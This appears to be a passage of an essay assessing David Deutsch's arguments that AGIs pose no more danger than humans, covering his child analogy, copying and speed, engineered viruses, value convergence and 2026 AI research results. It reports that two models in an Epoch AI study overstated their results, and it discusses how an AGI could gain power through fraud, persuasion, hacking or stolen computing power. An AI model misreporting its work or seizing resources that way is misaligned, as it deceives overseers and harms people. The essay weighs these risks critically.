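Deutsch's advice about AGIs is close to what TCS says about children, and he has made the comparison himself. In an interview with him, the investor Naval Ravikant moved from the subject of copying AGIs to the "untapped intelligence" of coerced children, and asked what a parent should do about a child who is going to take fentanyl. Deutsch said that children already take drugs in a society that uses force to stop them, so his critics need to show that treating children as people would make this worse. He said children are universal and are trying to integrate themselves into our culture. If schools succeeded in teaching everyone obedience and existing theories, no generation could improve on the last, which is the same argument as the one about the machine of 1900.

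Tanett grew up under TCS, so she had more reason than most interviewers to raise the parallel. But the notes to her two episodes on AI don't mention children, so they give no sign that she did.

The comparison between AGIs and children has limits. The builders of an AGI would have to give it some starting ideas, which parents don't do for a child. Children also begin small and helpless, so people have years to find out what they are like before they could do much damage, and people might not have that time with an AGI.

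### Speed and copies

An AGI with only the same range of ideas as a human would still get through a century of thinking in a year if it thought a hundred times faster. Deutsch told Patel that people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain so easily, and he seems right that AGIs would speed up first, since moving a program to a faster chip is routine and nobody knows how to do the same with a mind made of neurons.

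Deutsch has a better reply to the fear that an AGI would rapidly improve its own hardware. He argues that this would require scientific experiments, which take time however fast the experimenter thinks. Pinker agrees. But an AGI could gain power without doing experiments, through fraud, persuasion or breaking into other people's computers.

Copying raises a similar problem. Naval asked Deutsch what would happen if somebody copied a mind a billion times. Deutsch pointed out that two copies on one computer would each get half the memory and processing time, and that somebody would have to buy another computer to run a copy elsewhere. He expects more people and more creativity, but no explosion. He thinks society would have to modify "one person, one vote", but could manage this "with a bit of goodwill". His answer assumes that an AGI would pay for its computing power, but one that meant harm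 could steal it, as criminals already do by taking over strangers' machines.

Reuben Adams, who interviewed Deutsch in *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (2026), was puzzled by Deutsch's view that AGIs would be no more dangerous than humans. Adams's early questions included whether faster AIs could outcompete us and whether augmented humans would keep up.

### Harm without a person

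A program could also do great harm without being a person. In the conversation that Walker hosted, Pinker accepted that someone might use AI to engineer a virus and said we don't know whether the defenders would outsmart the attackers. He dismissed the story of an AI that cures cancer by killing everyone. Deutsch agreed with all of this as long as they were talking about AI, not AGI.

He thinks present AI should be made safe in the same way as driverless cars. The public decides whether the cars must be ten or a hundred times safer than human drivers, and engineers build them to that standard. He noted that a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament on the first day of its public demonstration. This approach suits cars and trains because each crash kills a few people and engineers can learn from it. An engineered virus might kill millions before anyone learned anything. Patel put to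 Tyler Cowen Deutsch's view that creative societies will invent protections faster than their enemies invent weapons. Cowen replied that destroying things is far easier than building them.

Deutsch's distinction between obedient tools and creative people also leaves out a program that pursues a fixed goal in ways its makers didn't foresee. Such a program might reach a dead end, as he predicts, but it could do a lot of damage before then.

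### Whether values converge

Deutsch believes that "all evils are due to lack of knowledge", as he told Naval. On this view, an AGI that could discover its mistakes about physics could also discover its moral mistakes. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay that tries to reconcile his ideas with those of LessWrong, asks how this covers a swindler who seduces a widow for her savings, or what would happen if ISIS learned to build nuclear weapons. Deutsch could reply that the swindler and ISIS lack moral knowledge, which may be true, but people can learn to make weapons much faster than they learn not to want to use them.

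Many AI safety researchers hold the orthogonality thesis, which says that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. Adams and Deutsch discussed it, with Hitler as an example. The argument from 1900 suggests that a creative mind must be able to revise its values, but not that it would revise them in our favour.

Deutsch also points to how well societies already do with humans. He told Pinker that at most one child in 100 million or so grows up to be a serious danger to society, or about 80 people alive today. He thinks we could do better with AGIs if we took the problem seriously. But children differ, so one who turns out badly grows up among millions who don't, while a billion copies of one AGI would all start with the same flaws. This objection is hard for Deutsch to dismiss because it applies even if AGIs would be people.

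### The AI results of 2026

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a test for general intelligence in which a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity, and explains why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. He thinks human thinking is primarily about "choosing motivations", so the story behind the discovery matters to him as well as the discovery.

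AI has since made discoveries of its own in mathematics. In May 2026 The Decoder reported, in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. This refutes the view that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out.

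The sociologist Harry Collins would discount such results. He wrote *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* days after OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow in September 2026. He argues that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, such as games with fixed rules, but that scientists have to agree on what counts as data and invent language for problems nobody foresaw.

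Deutsch can't easily use this defence. He might want to class mathematics with chess, since he told Patel that a program might work out good chess for itself but could not have had the idea of the smartphone. But he told Naval that people create mathematical knowledge in the same way as knowledge of physics or psychology. If a mathematician would have needed creativity to disprove Erdős's conjecture, he needs to explain how a program did it without any. He could again credit the people who designed the search, but that is harder to accept for a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for eighty years.

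Another result fits his 2023 view better. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI described asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had information about the method.

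This is evidence that those models were poor at inventing research methods. By Deutsch's standard, though, it can't show that they lack creativity altogether. He told Patel that people who can't find the expiry date on a driving licence could still learn quantum computing if they wanted to and acquired the necessary background, unless they had serious brain damage. By the same reasoning, failing a task doesn't by itself show that a program isn't a universal explainer.

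Neither result bears on whether a program has an inner life or rights. Neither model chose its problem in the way Altman's test requires, since the achievement in both cases was solving it. But the Erdős result does affect Deutsch's reassurance about risk. If the model disproved the conjecture without being creative, then programs that aren't people can do more than he allowed, for good or harm. If it was creative in his sense, then by his own argument it is a person, and OpenAI should not put it to work without its consent.

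The questions about language models on Tanett's podcast date from April 2023. Deutsch has continued to discuss the subject, and the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* programme lists a discussion with him on 30 July 2026 called "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence".
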